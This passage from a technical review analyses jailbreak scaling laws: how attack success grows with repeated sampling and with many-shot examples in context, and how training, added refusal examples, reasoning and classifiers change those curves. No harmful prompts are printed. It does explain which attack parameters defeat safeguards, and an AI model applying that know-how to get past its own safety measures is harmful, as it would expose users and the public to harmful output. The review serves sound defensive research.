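The constants differ between the two cases, and the change also depended on the model. With added text, Llama-3.2-3B's curve bent strongly away from a straight line on the log-log graph, while that of a stronger model, referred to as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed approximately straight. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports qualitatively similar trends for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, two methods of producing the added text and two sets of requests.

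The exponential factor appears when no request has a rate close to zero. In the notation used here, Halder and colleagues assume that the lowest rate in the population is 1 − e^(−μ), which is close to μ when μ is small. They also assume that the share of requests close to this minimum shrinks as a power ν of the distance from it. Under these assumptions, they prove that the remaining share has the second form above. If the minimum is zero, μ is also zero, so the exponential factor equals 1 and the power law returns.

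Suppose that, in the earlier example, the added text gives every request in the unequal set an extra, independent 0.001 chance of success on each attempt. This multiplies the remaining share by 0.999^N. After 100 attempts, it lowers the share only from 22% to 20%, which would be hard to notice. After 1,000 it lowers the share from 11% to 4.2%, and after 10,000 from 5.7% to 0.0003%. The curve bends at around 1/μ attempts, so the results of a test that stops well before then will look like a pure power law.

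To explain where such a minimum could come from, Halder and colleagues borrow the spin glass model from physics. A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms each point up or down and pull on one another in random, conflicting ways. As a result, it has many separate low-energy arrangements instead of a single best one. In their model, an answer is a string of ups and downs, and the prompt sets the random pulls. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^(−βH), where H is its energy and β is a constant that controls how strongly low energies dominate (it is unrelated to the β of the Beta distribution). Low-energy answers form clusters, and the researchers label some of the large clusters unsafe. The attacker's text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers toward the unsafe clusters. When the field is weak, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe and the average still follows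 a power law. A strong field gives even the safest prompts some minimum chance of an unsafe answer.

The model shows that a single mechanism can produce the assumptions about the rates. However, the measured curves are weak evidence for that particular mechanism, because anything that sets a minimum rate gives an exponential factor. The density proportional to 1/p in the previous paper gave one without assuming any physical mechanism. A judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers would also give one.

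### An exponent that drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the interpretation of the exponential regime. The paper's model, which also comes from physics, treats a harmful answer as the crossing of a barrier. For one wording of a request, the chance of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

(or 1, if that expression exceeds 1). The barrier α is fixed for each request, η varies randomly between wordings, and T is the sampling temperature. This α again differs from Feng and colleagues' α. Averaging over wordings gives each request one per-attempt rate. Across requests, the barriers approximately follow a bell curve, so the logarithms of the rates do too, which makes the distribution of rates approximately log-normal.

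A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small rates than any power of p would give. Suppose the median rate is 0.01 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. Then 50% of requests have rates below 0.01, 16% below 0.001, 2.3% below 0.0001 and 0.13% below 0.00001. Because the requests remaining after N attempts are roughly those with rates below 1/N, these are also roughly the shares remaining after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. The exponents between successive points are about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, so the line on the log-log graph keeps getting steeper.

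Biroli derives an approximate formula for the whole curve. Write p₀ for the median rate and σ for the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rates. Then

1 − ASR ≈ exp(−(W² + 2W)/(2σ²)) / √(1 + W)

where W is the solution of W·e^W = σ²·N·p₀. The local exponent, which is the steepness of the log-log curve at a given N, is

W/σ² + W/(2(1 + W)²)

For large N this grows roughly as log(N·p₀)/σ². It has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a short stretch of the curve can easily look straight.

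The main tests used two instruction-trained Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 400 requests from AdvBench, another public test set. Each attempt added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. Biroli fitted the log-normal model to results for 100 noisy versions of each request, used it to predict the remaining share for up to 10,000 versions, and compared the predictions with measurements from a separate run. The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the remaining share, for two automated judges and for a rule that requires both to agree.

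| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.09 means the prediction is off by a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 0.29 means it is off by a factor of nearly 2. Feng and colleagues' GPT-4.1-mini forecast has an error of 0.16 on the same scale, so their results and Biroli's are compatible even though they look very different.

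The log-normal model has the smallest error in every row. It also did better than the Beta distribution when fitted to half of the requests and tested on the other half, and on a second set of 200 requests. But the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 noisy versions, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times as many as the run it predicted, so rates well below 1 in 100 were already visible in the data. Feng and colleagues had a harder task in this respect, because they predicted 1,000 attempts from 100.

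For the 7-billion-parameter model with Granite Guardian as judge, the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. With the parameters Biroli fitted for this case, the formula above gives about 0.50 at 100 attempts and 0.96 at 1,000, so the measured exponent rose more slowly than predicted. The agreement was closer with the HarmBench judge, where the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000 and the fitted model gave 0.13 and 0.63.

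A rising exponent is also consistent with the Beta distribution, which gives a power law only once N is large compared with β. With α = 1 and β = 100, the remaining share is exactly 100/(100 + N), and its local exponent is 0.23 at 30 attempts, 0.5 at 100, 0.91 at 1,000 and 0.97 at 3,000, fairly close to the Granite Guardian measurements. The Beta exponent eventually levels off at α, but data up to a few thousand attempts cannot rule out a plateau at higher N. The prediction errors are therefore better evidence for the log-normal model than the rising exponent is.

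### Two explanations of the exponential regime

Biroli also saw exponential decline at large N, but attributed it to the limited number of requests. In a finite set, one request has the lowest success rate, p. Once all the easier requests have succeeded, the average depends only on that one, and the share of requests still unsuccessful becomes (1 − p)^N divided by the number of requests. Exponential decline must therefore occur in any finite set whose rates are all above zero, whatever distribution the requests came from, and it starts at around 1/p attempts.

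For the 3-billion-parameter model judged by Granite Guardian, the hardest of the 400 requests had a rate of about 0.009, so the curve turned exponential after only about 100 attempts. The local exponent then rose from about 2 to about 100. A human check found that most of the apparent successes on the hardest requests were false alarms by the judge. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the fitted model puts the change at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the test. Biroli also drew random subsets of the requests, and the curves for larger subsets turned exponential later, as the explanation requires.

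The size of this effect depends heavily on the spread of rates. If 159 requests came from the density 0.3·p^(−0.7), the lowest rate would typically be about 0.00000005, and the exponential regime would start only after about 20 million attempts. This is why Hughes and colleagues saw nearly straight lines for commercial models with just 159 requests. Many of those requests had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, whereas the requests sent to Llama 3 8B had all succeeded after far fewer.

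Halder and Biroli describe the same mathematical effect, an average that turns exponential because the lowest rate is above zero, but they disagree about where that rate comes from. Halder and colleagues argue that the attacker's text sets a minimum rate for the whole population of requests, so adding more requests to the test would not remove it. Biroli treats it as the lowest rate that happens to be in the sample, and a larger sample would usually contain a lower one.

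The finite-set explanation could also account for the pattern in Halder and colleagues' results. Text that weakens refusals raises the rate for the hardest request along with the others, so the exponential regime starts at a smaller N, which may fall within the range tested. Against a stronger model, the hardest request may still have too low a rate for the exponential regime to appear in that range. But this explanation has not been established for their data. Biroli's experiments used random noise, and the paper explicitly excludes attacks that optimise their text step by step, the kind Halder and colleagues used. The subset test would help to check the explanation. If the exponential regime starts at larger N as the number of requests grows, the size of the set is responsible. If the start settles at a fixed N, there is a real minimum rate, although the judge's false alarms could be creating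 it.

### What the exponent measures

On any of these accounts, the exponent describes how difficulty is spread across a set of requests, particularly among the hardest ones, rather than any single request. A low exponent means the rates extend over many powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in attempts reaches only a modest share of the remaining requests.

The exponent therefore depends heavily on which requests are in the test set. In the worked example, 13% of the requests have rates below 0.001. Without them, fewer than one in 20,000 requests would remain after 10,000 attempts, compared with 5.7% of the full set, and there would be no power law at large N. Adding requests that always succeed would leave the exponent unchanged. If they made up half of the new set, the remaining share would be half as large at every N.

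A safeguard that divides every per-attempt rate by the same factor shifts the line without changing its exponent. To halve the exponent, a safeguard would have to reduce the rates for the hardest requests by a much larger factor than the rates for the easy ones. Squaring every rate, for example, turns 0.1 into 0.01 but 0.001 into 0.000001.

The attack procedure also matters. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to the text with text written by a model trained for the purpose. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes succeeded less often on the first attempt but more often by the 15th. The researchers caution that their fitted values are specific to a set of requests and a combination of attacker, model and judge. In Biroli's tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, doubling the noise strength reduced the spread σ from 1.60 to 0.54.

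Even the choice of judge can change the estimated exponent. When Biroli had both judges label the same 12 million answers, the estimated spread was 0.55 with Granite Guardian and 1.16 with HarmBench. In the log-normal model, the exponent at large N is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so this difference alone changes the exponent by a factor of about four at the same N·p₀.

The per-attempt rates in these experiments are averages over wordings, so the exponent does not show whether a model has a small chance of failing on every wording or a high chance of failing on a few.

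## How harmful output rises with examples in the context

Many-shot prompting can make harmful output likely on a single attempt because it changes the probabilities of a model's answers. Earlier researchers had tried the technique with a few examples in short prompts, and Anil and colleagues made the first systematic measurements with hundreds of examples.

### Measurements on Claude 2.0

The researchers ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Each prompt contained a fictitious dialogue in which an assistant repeatedly misbehaved, followed by the test question. They studied whether the model would comply with harmful requests, give yes-or-no answers typical of a malign personality, and insult people who asked harmless questions. Claude 2.0 also judged the answers to harmful requests, using a prompt that included about a dozen labelled answers. Its judgements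 matched the researchers' hand labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, for four categories of request.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

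With 205 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three-fifths of the harmful requests, depending on the category. Anil and colleagues' summary of the Claude 2.0 results, that the attack does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, is therefore slightly too simple. The rate of insults rose much sooner, passing 50% at about 8 examples and 90% at 256. On the personality questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the malign answer almost every time once the prompt contained about 128 examples.

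The researchers saw no plateau up to nearly 70,000 tokens, the length of their longest prompts of harmful requests. But growth slowed for discriminatory requests, whose rate rose by only 3 points between 128 and 205 examples, while the rates for the other categories rose by 10 to 21.

### The fitted curve

Success rates reveal little while harmful answers are rare. With 8 examples or fewer, the rates for harmful requests are no larger than the judge's own error rate. The researchers therefore also took a set of harmful answers, computed the negative log-likelihood of each after n examples, and averaged the results. They fitted this curve:

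mean negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

With one example, the formula gives C + K, so C is how far the curve can fall from there to its floor, K, and α sets how quickly it falls. If K is zero, the probability of the answer approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. If K is 3, the probability never exceeds e^(−3), or about 5%, however many examples the prompt contains.

For yes-or-no questions, the scored word is nearly the only possible harmful answer, so its probability is close to the rate of harmful answers per attempt. For long answers, the probability of the scored text is far below that rate. The scored answers to harmful requests had negative log-likelihoods in the hundreds, and a value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^-174. Yet with 64 examples in the context, Claude 2.0 already complied with 14% to 37% of these requests, using different wording from the scored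 answers.

The slopes for long answers are also gentle. The researchers' graph for harmful requests shows a drop from roughly 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 examples, which implies an exponent of only 0.08 if K is zero.

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues try a variant that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. Unlike the main formula, the variant is finite when there are no examples, and it fits better when there are few. They acknowledge that the better fit may come from the extra constant.

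### A different law from repeated sampling

The graphs for repeated sampling and many-shot prompting look alike because both plot the negative logarithm of a probability against a count on log-log axes. But in repeated sampling the probability is the share of requests that have produced at least one harmful answer within N attempts, while in many-shot prompting it is the probability of a given answer in one attempt after n examples.

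The two measures also average at different stages. Repeated-sampling studies average the success rates over requests and then take the negative logarithm, while Anil and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each answer's probability and then average. For two answers with probabilities 0.5 and 10^-12, the first method gives 1.4 and the second gives 14.2. A few extremely unlikely answers can therefore dominate the many-shot measure while hardly affecting the repeated-sampling one.

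The exponents also have different origins, so an exponent of 0.3 for attempts isn't comparable to an exponent of 0.3 for examples. In repeated sampling, the exponent reflects how the rate of harmful output varies across requests. In many-shot prompting, each example changes the rate, so even a single request could follow a power law. The exponent then describes how fast the model picks up a pattern.

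The two kinds of growth also require different limits. A provider can limit how many times someone sends a request, but this does nothing against a single long prompt. Limiting context length would help against long prompts, but it would also hinder everyone who needs long contexts for ordinary work.

### Harmless tasks, model size and topic

Anil and colleagues also tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on harmless tasks, using six sets of questions about logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the expected answers again fell as a power law as the number of examples grew. This suggests that many-shot prompting works through the model's general ability to learn from examples, which researchers have variously explained by Bayesian updating, by attention components called induction heads and by a drift in the model's internal representations. If so, a defence that suppresses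 harmful learning may also damage useful learning.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. This is awkward for safety because learning quickly from examples is part of what makes larger models more useful. But in the appendix, which covers an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changes only the level of the curve, not the exponent, fitted two harmless tasks well. It did not fit the psychopathy questions. So whether size affects the speed of learning depends partly on the task and on the formula.

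The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request, as long as they were varied. For requests about deception, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples from discrimination alone failed. Most other categories showed a similar pattern, although mismatched examples usually lowered the success rate somewhat. Examples on one subject apparently demonstrate compliance only on that subject, and it takes a varied set to demonstrate general compliance.

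In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with public weights on 50 harmful requests, using contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found, however, that the length of the context predicted an attack's success better than the number of examples did. Harmless examples were often as effective as harmful ones, and varying the topics gave no consistent advantage. Success typically peaked in short contexts, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

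These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In the main experiments, the prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged unsafe answers, so the curves combine its effect with that of the examples. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. Kim and colleagues also took their examples from public datasets, and suggest that this might explain why variety did not help. Still, their results are a reason not to attribute every failure in a long context to learning from the examples, because some models may become less reliable at refusing as the context grows.

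### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during ordinary post-training, both supervised learning on good answers and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely when the context held few examples, but the exponent hardly changed. (According to one graph's caption, the intercept fell, but the text and the plotted curves show it rising.) To check whether reinforcement learning had merely sharpened the model's probabilities, as a lower temperature would, they also varied the temperature. This moved the intercept much less than the training had.

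They then trained models specifically to respond well to many-shot prompts. The training prompts had up to 10 examples and the test prompts up to 30. With both supervised and reinforcement learning, the intercept again rose while the slope and K stayed about the same. But when the examples in the context showed good behaviour, the slope after supervised training was close to zero, because the model already gave good answers and had nothing left to learn from the examples.

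To see what a higher intercept is worth, take K = 0 and solve the formula for the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a value y:

n = (C/y)^(1/α)

With α = 0.3, doubling C multiplies n by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Halving α squares n instead. The table converts some invented values to probabilities for a single answer.

| Examples | C = 10, α = 0.3 | C doubled to 20 | α halved to 0.15 | K raised to 3 |
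|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 8% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 28% | 8% | 2.6% |

Doubling C gives by far the best protection against short prompts, but the advantage shrinks as examples are added. Making the prompt ten times longer is also not much of an obstacle now. If 205 examples take up 70,000 tokens, ten times as many take up 700,000, which fits in a million-token context. Squaring the number of examples would require 42,000 of them and about 14 million tokens.

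Raising the intercept C helps more when the exponent α is smaller. At α = 0.1, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1,000, and raising C by 10% multiplies it by 2.6. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept could be enough for a model whose context has a fixed limit. They do not consider it a lasting solution, because other attack techniques can lower the intercept again. They think a lasting defence has to reduce the exponent or raise K.

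### Training that flattened the slope

A later experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did reduce it. (Panickssery was also one of Anil's co-authors.) In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot prompts that ended with an appropriate answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

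On prompts that demonstrated insults, training changed the slope on log-log axes from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional examples no longer made insults more likely. The slope after training was also zero or slightly positive on two of three sets of harmful requests. On the third set, it was still −0.011. The researchers estimate that the trained model would start complying with requests from that set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the context they had available.

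The answers the model generated also improved after training. With the longest prompts, which had 48 examples for most sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 4% of the original model's answers to the insult prompts appropriate, and 100% of the trained model's. For the harmful requests, the share judged appropriate was between 56% and 79% before training and between 96% and 99% after. These were greedy answers, one for each of 100 prompts, so they would not reveal a small rate of harmful answers per attempt.

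Ackerman and Panickssery also tested input sanitisation, in which the provider removes markers in a user's text that imitate the start of a real user or assistant turn. Without extra training, this led to appropriate answers for 99% to 100% of harmful requests, but for only 27% of the insult prompts. They suspect it worked partly because a small model struggles to recognise a dialogue with unfamiliar markers. A larger model might do so easily. Anil and colleagues found that changing the markers on Claude 2.0 shifted the intercept but not the slope, and if anything made the examples more effective.

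Training flattened the slope here but not for Anil and colleagues. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the unfamiliar markers they put in half of their many-shot training prompts, and report that without these the benefit did not extend beyond the training set. But the two studies also differed in prompt length. Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 examples of harmful requests and up to 65 of insults, and tested on at most 48. Their result shows that training can flatten the curve within the range of lengths it covers, but does not show whether it does so at 500 examples.

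The training did little harm to ordinary learning where the researchers measured it. The trained model did as well as the original on a task that it could solve only by learning a rule from up to 64 examples in the prompt. This single task is limited evidence that learning from examples survived in general, especially as the training data included similar puzzles. The trained model scored 7.7 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, not significantly different from the original's 7.9, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in real user conversations, it preferred the original's 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. The researchers attributed this to a change in style.

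### Defences that add text to the prompt

A provider can also add text to the prompt before the model processes it. When Anil and colleagues placed 20 examples of refusals ahead of prompts with 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%, though the researchers did not test how the warnings affect ordinary use. Warnings work less well on some models. On Llama-3.1-8B, *PANDAS* (2025) reports that a reminder to behave responsibly helped when there were few harmful examples, lost its effect as more were added, and made harmful answers more common at 128.

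In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. They tested it against prompts with 32 to 256 harmful examples. The table shows the highest success rate in that range for each model.

| Model | No defence | With one refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
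| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 2.1% |

The position of a refusal example affected how well it worked. On Llama, the success rate was 58% when the example came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when the same example came in the middle. The 20 refusals in the earlier test may have had so little effect because they all came first.

With the defence, success stayed low and roughly flat from 32 to 256 examples. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the exponent is flat. Claude 2.0's success rates also stayed near 1% from 1 to 8 examples, while the likelihood of harmful answers was already rising. Chen and colleagues measured only success rates, so they could have missed a similar rise while success stayed at 2% to 4%. Their figures for growth without the defence also need some caution, because they give Qwen's 39.5% as the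 result for 256 examples in one place and for 32 in another.

The defence had little effect on benchmark results. Llama's average score over seven tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6, compared with scores of 31.3 and 32.1 under two defences that retrain the model. Its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test, while one of the retrained models reached 28%. None of this directly tests learning from examples. Such a test would be useful because the defence puts its own example where an example has the most influence.

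### Reasoning and separate classifiers

Letting a model reason for longer can also counteract the examples. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini mathematics problems along with many examples of wrong answers. The examples were in a part of the prompt that the models had been told to ignore. More examples produced more wrong answers. But for any number of examples, the attack's success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had not been trained against this attack.

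For harmful requests, however, additional reasoning did not clearly reduce the attack success rate, which was below 5% on the original requests and reached 25% on a reworded set. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since people often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but may not help when the rule is vague.

Classifiers that screen prompts and answers are less reliable on long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on short harmful passages hidden in harmless encyclopedia text. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the passages in 250-word texts but 25% in 32,000-word texts, mainly because the harmful part made up a smaller share of the longer texts. Checking a text in shorter pieces restored much of the lost accuracy but required more computation. Screening with classifiers doesn't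 change the model's ability to learn from examples, and it may block legitimate material.

### Models released since 2025

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four models with 4 to 128 examples and 1,404 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance rose with the share of examples that were harmful. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it stayed low and almost flat. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained this model against many-shot prompts, but they have no direct evidence. Because they report compliance rates rather than negative log-likelihoods, it is unclear, as with the added refusal example, whether GPT-OSS-20B has a lower exponent or just a very high intercept.

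Mixing in harmless examples, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request, made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with the harmful request at the end. It had no clear effect on OLMo and made GPT-OSS very slightly more likely to comply. The effect also depended on the stage of training. In a version of OLMo that had been trained only to imitate good answers, harmless examples increased compliance with the harmful request. After preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, they no longer did.

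In another test, Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same short phrase and checked whether the models copied it. Llama used a neutral phrase in 87% of its refusals, so it had picked up the format of the examples even when it rejected the behaviour they showed. Gemma often copied the phrase when it complied but almost never when it refused. Llama, at least, can therefore resist harmful examples while still learning from them, though copying an opening phrase is much simpler than learning a new task.

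## Whether the context selects a behaviour the model already has

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of authors, including some who would help with anything. Examples of compliance in a prompt may only indicate which kind the model should imitate next, rather than teach it to comply. On this selection account, post-training makes harmful behaviour improbable without removing it, and a suitable context makes it probable again.

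### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose a model acts as a mixture of two behaviours, a harmful one with weight w and a safe one with weight 1 − w. Suppose also that each example in the context is r times as likely under the harmful behaviour as under the safe one, whatever the other examples are. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of the harmful behaviour by r, so after n examples

posterior odds = w/(1 − w) · r^n

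Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log posterior odds = log(w/(1 − w)) + n·log r

The first term is the prior, which post-training can lower. The second is the evidence, which grows by the same amount with each example.

If w is 10^-6 and r is 4, ten examples multiply the odds of the harmful behaviour by 4^10, or about a million, which makes the two behaviours about equally likely. The weight of the harmful behaviour rises abruptly, from 0.1% after five examples to 99.9% after fifteen. Cutting w to 10^-12 only moves the point of even odds to 20 examples, because ten more examples multiply the odds by another million or so. After the same cut, someone who just repeats a request would need a million times as many attempts.

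### A bound on prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more general version of this result. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and split the model's distribution over text into a harmful component and the rest. The harmful component must have a weight w above zero, and its average score must be at most some negative number γ after any preceding text. It must also stay distinguishable from the rest, meaning that in text sampled from the harmful component, each new sentence is on average more likely under that component than under the rest, by more than d in log probability, however long the text already is.

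Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With d = log 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 13 sentences for w = 10^-6 and 23 for w = 10^-12. Other safeguards also only lengthen the prompt. For example, if the provider draws N answers and shows the best-behaved one, the bound grows by log(N)/d, or five sentences for a thousand answers.

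The assumption that w is above zero is easy to satisfy, because a model gives every string some probability. The requirement that harmful behaviour persists is harder to satisfy. Suppose a model writes each sentence independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. One could define its harmful component as the 100-sentence texts in which every sentence is harmful, with a weight of 10^-600. Each harmful sentence is about a million times likelier under that component, so the bound is slightly more than 100 sentences, which is longer than the text. The theorem is only informative if one harmful sentence makes the next more likely. Human writing probably has this property, since someone who writes one abusive sentence is likely to write another.

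Real models may not meet the other conditions exactly. A character who is malicious in most contexts may behave well in some, and the fiftieth example of a behaviour is probably less informative than the first. Wolf and colleagues note that the result can still hold if the margin d shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, although the prompt then has to be longer.

Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the harmful one. As they put longer passages of its text in the context, the ordinary chat model's output became more like the copy's. Across the behaviours tested, they estimated d at 5 to 20 and log(1/w) at 18 to 30, which corresponds to weights of about 10^-8 to 10^-13. For disagreeable behaviour, the fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to elicit it,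 close to what they observed. These estimates are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to what is strictly an upper bound.

The margin d was about a fifth as large for the pretrained model as for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that reinforcement learning makes harmful behaviour less probable but also easier to distinguish. If training multiplied log(1/w) by four and d by five, a shorter prompt would be enough to elicit that behaviour.

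### Why two behaviours do not give a power law

In the simple mixture, the weight of the harmful behaviour follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The table continues the example with w = 10^-6 and r = 4, on the assumption that only the harmful behaviour produces the scored answer.

| Examples | Weight of harmful behaviour | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.0016% | 11.0 |
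| 4 | 0.026% | 8.3 |
| 8 | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| 16 | 99.98% | 0.0002 |

A power law would have a constant exponent, but the exponents between successive rows here are 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 13.5. On log-log axes the curve falls more and more steeply, whereas Anil and colleagues measured nearly straight lines. The selection account does not explain those lines on its own.

Later examples may count for less than earlier ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models the evidence as growing as n^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, the case above reaches even odds at about 100 examples, or about 400 with the lower prior. This stretches the curve but does not make it a power law, because the negative log-likelihood still eventually falls too steeply. For a power law at high probabilities, the log odds would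 have to grow in proportion to log n, so that the hundredth example adds only about a hundredth as much as the first.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested the idea of a prior by trying to change it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about five undesirable personas, such as a narcissist, with up to 128 examples in the context. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward or away from a persona. In their formula, steering changes only the prior, so it should shift the learning curve by an amount proportional to the vector's strength. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This is better evidence than a good fit to a single curve, although high correlations are fairly easy to get when most curves rise from near 0 to near 1.

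Variation among requests could also produce a power law, much as it does in repeated sampling. Write L for minus the logarithm of the prior odds, and λ for log r. For one request, the negative log-likelihood after n examples is log(1 + e^(L−nλ)). If λ varies among requests, with a density close to C·λ^(b−1) near zero, then substituting u = nλ gives an average at large n of about

C·n^(−b) · ∫ log(1 + e^(L−u)) u^(b−1) du

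with u running from 0 to infinity. The integral does not contain n, so the average falls as a power law with exponent b. The prior affects only the integral. Post-training that lowered the prior would therefore raise the intercept and leave the exponent alone, as Anil and colleagues found. However, this explanation requires some requests for which an example carries almost no evidence. Separate curves for individual requests could show whether such requests exist, but an average cannot.

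Long answers are harder to explain as the selection of an existing behaviour. In Anil and colleagues' tests, the negative log-likelihood of the scored harmful answers fell by roughly 160 between 1 and 64 examples. If the examples only shifted weight between two fixed behaviours, the harmful one must have started with a weight below e^-160, or about 10^-70. If each example provided equal evidence, that weight would still have been about 10^-35 after 32 examples, when Claude 2.0 was already complying with 4% to 18% of the requests. So the examples must also affect the wording of harmful answers, perhaps by indicating a style, length or topic. A mixture of many narrow behaviours could account for this, but selecting among thousands of them is hard to distinguish from learning a new one.

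### Testing the Bayesian curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian curve with other formulas. Their law gives the probability of the next example after n examples of the same behaviour:

[ρ₁·P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂·P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁·P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂·P₂^(Kn)]

Here ρ₁ is the prior of the behaviour shown in the examples, and P₁ is the probability that behaviour gives each example. ρ₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for the alternatives. The constant K lets an example count for more or less than one Bayesian update. When K = 1, the formula reduces to the simple mixture with r = P₁/P₂.

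The researchers first used a setting where they knew the true priors. They trained small models on artificial text drawn in equal parts from five random generators. The priors inferred from the models' learning curves were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. K was also higher when the examples were longer and so carried more information.

They then compared how well each formula fitted the curves and how well it predicted the rest of a curve from the first 5% of its points. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability.

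| Formula | Fit to the whole curve | Forecast from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Power law with a finite start | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, no shared parameters | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The fits to the whole curve barely distinguish the formulas. The main Bayesian version made the best forecasts, but the version without shared parameters, which follows the theory more literally, made the worst, so the advantage depends partly on having fewer parameters to fit. On seven real models from the Llama and Gemma families, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

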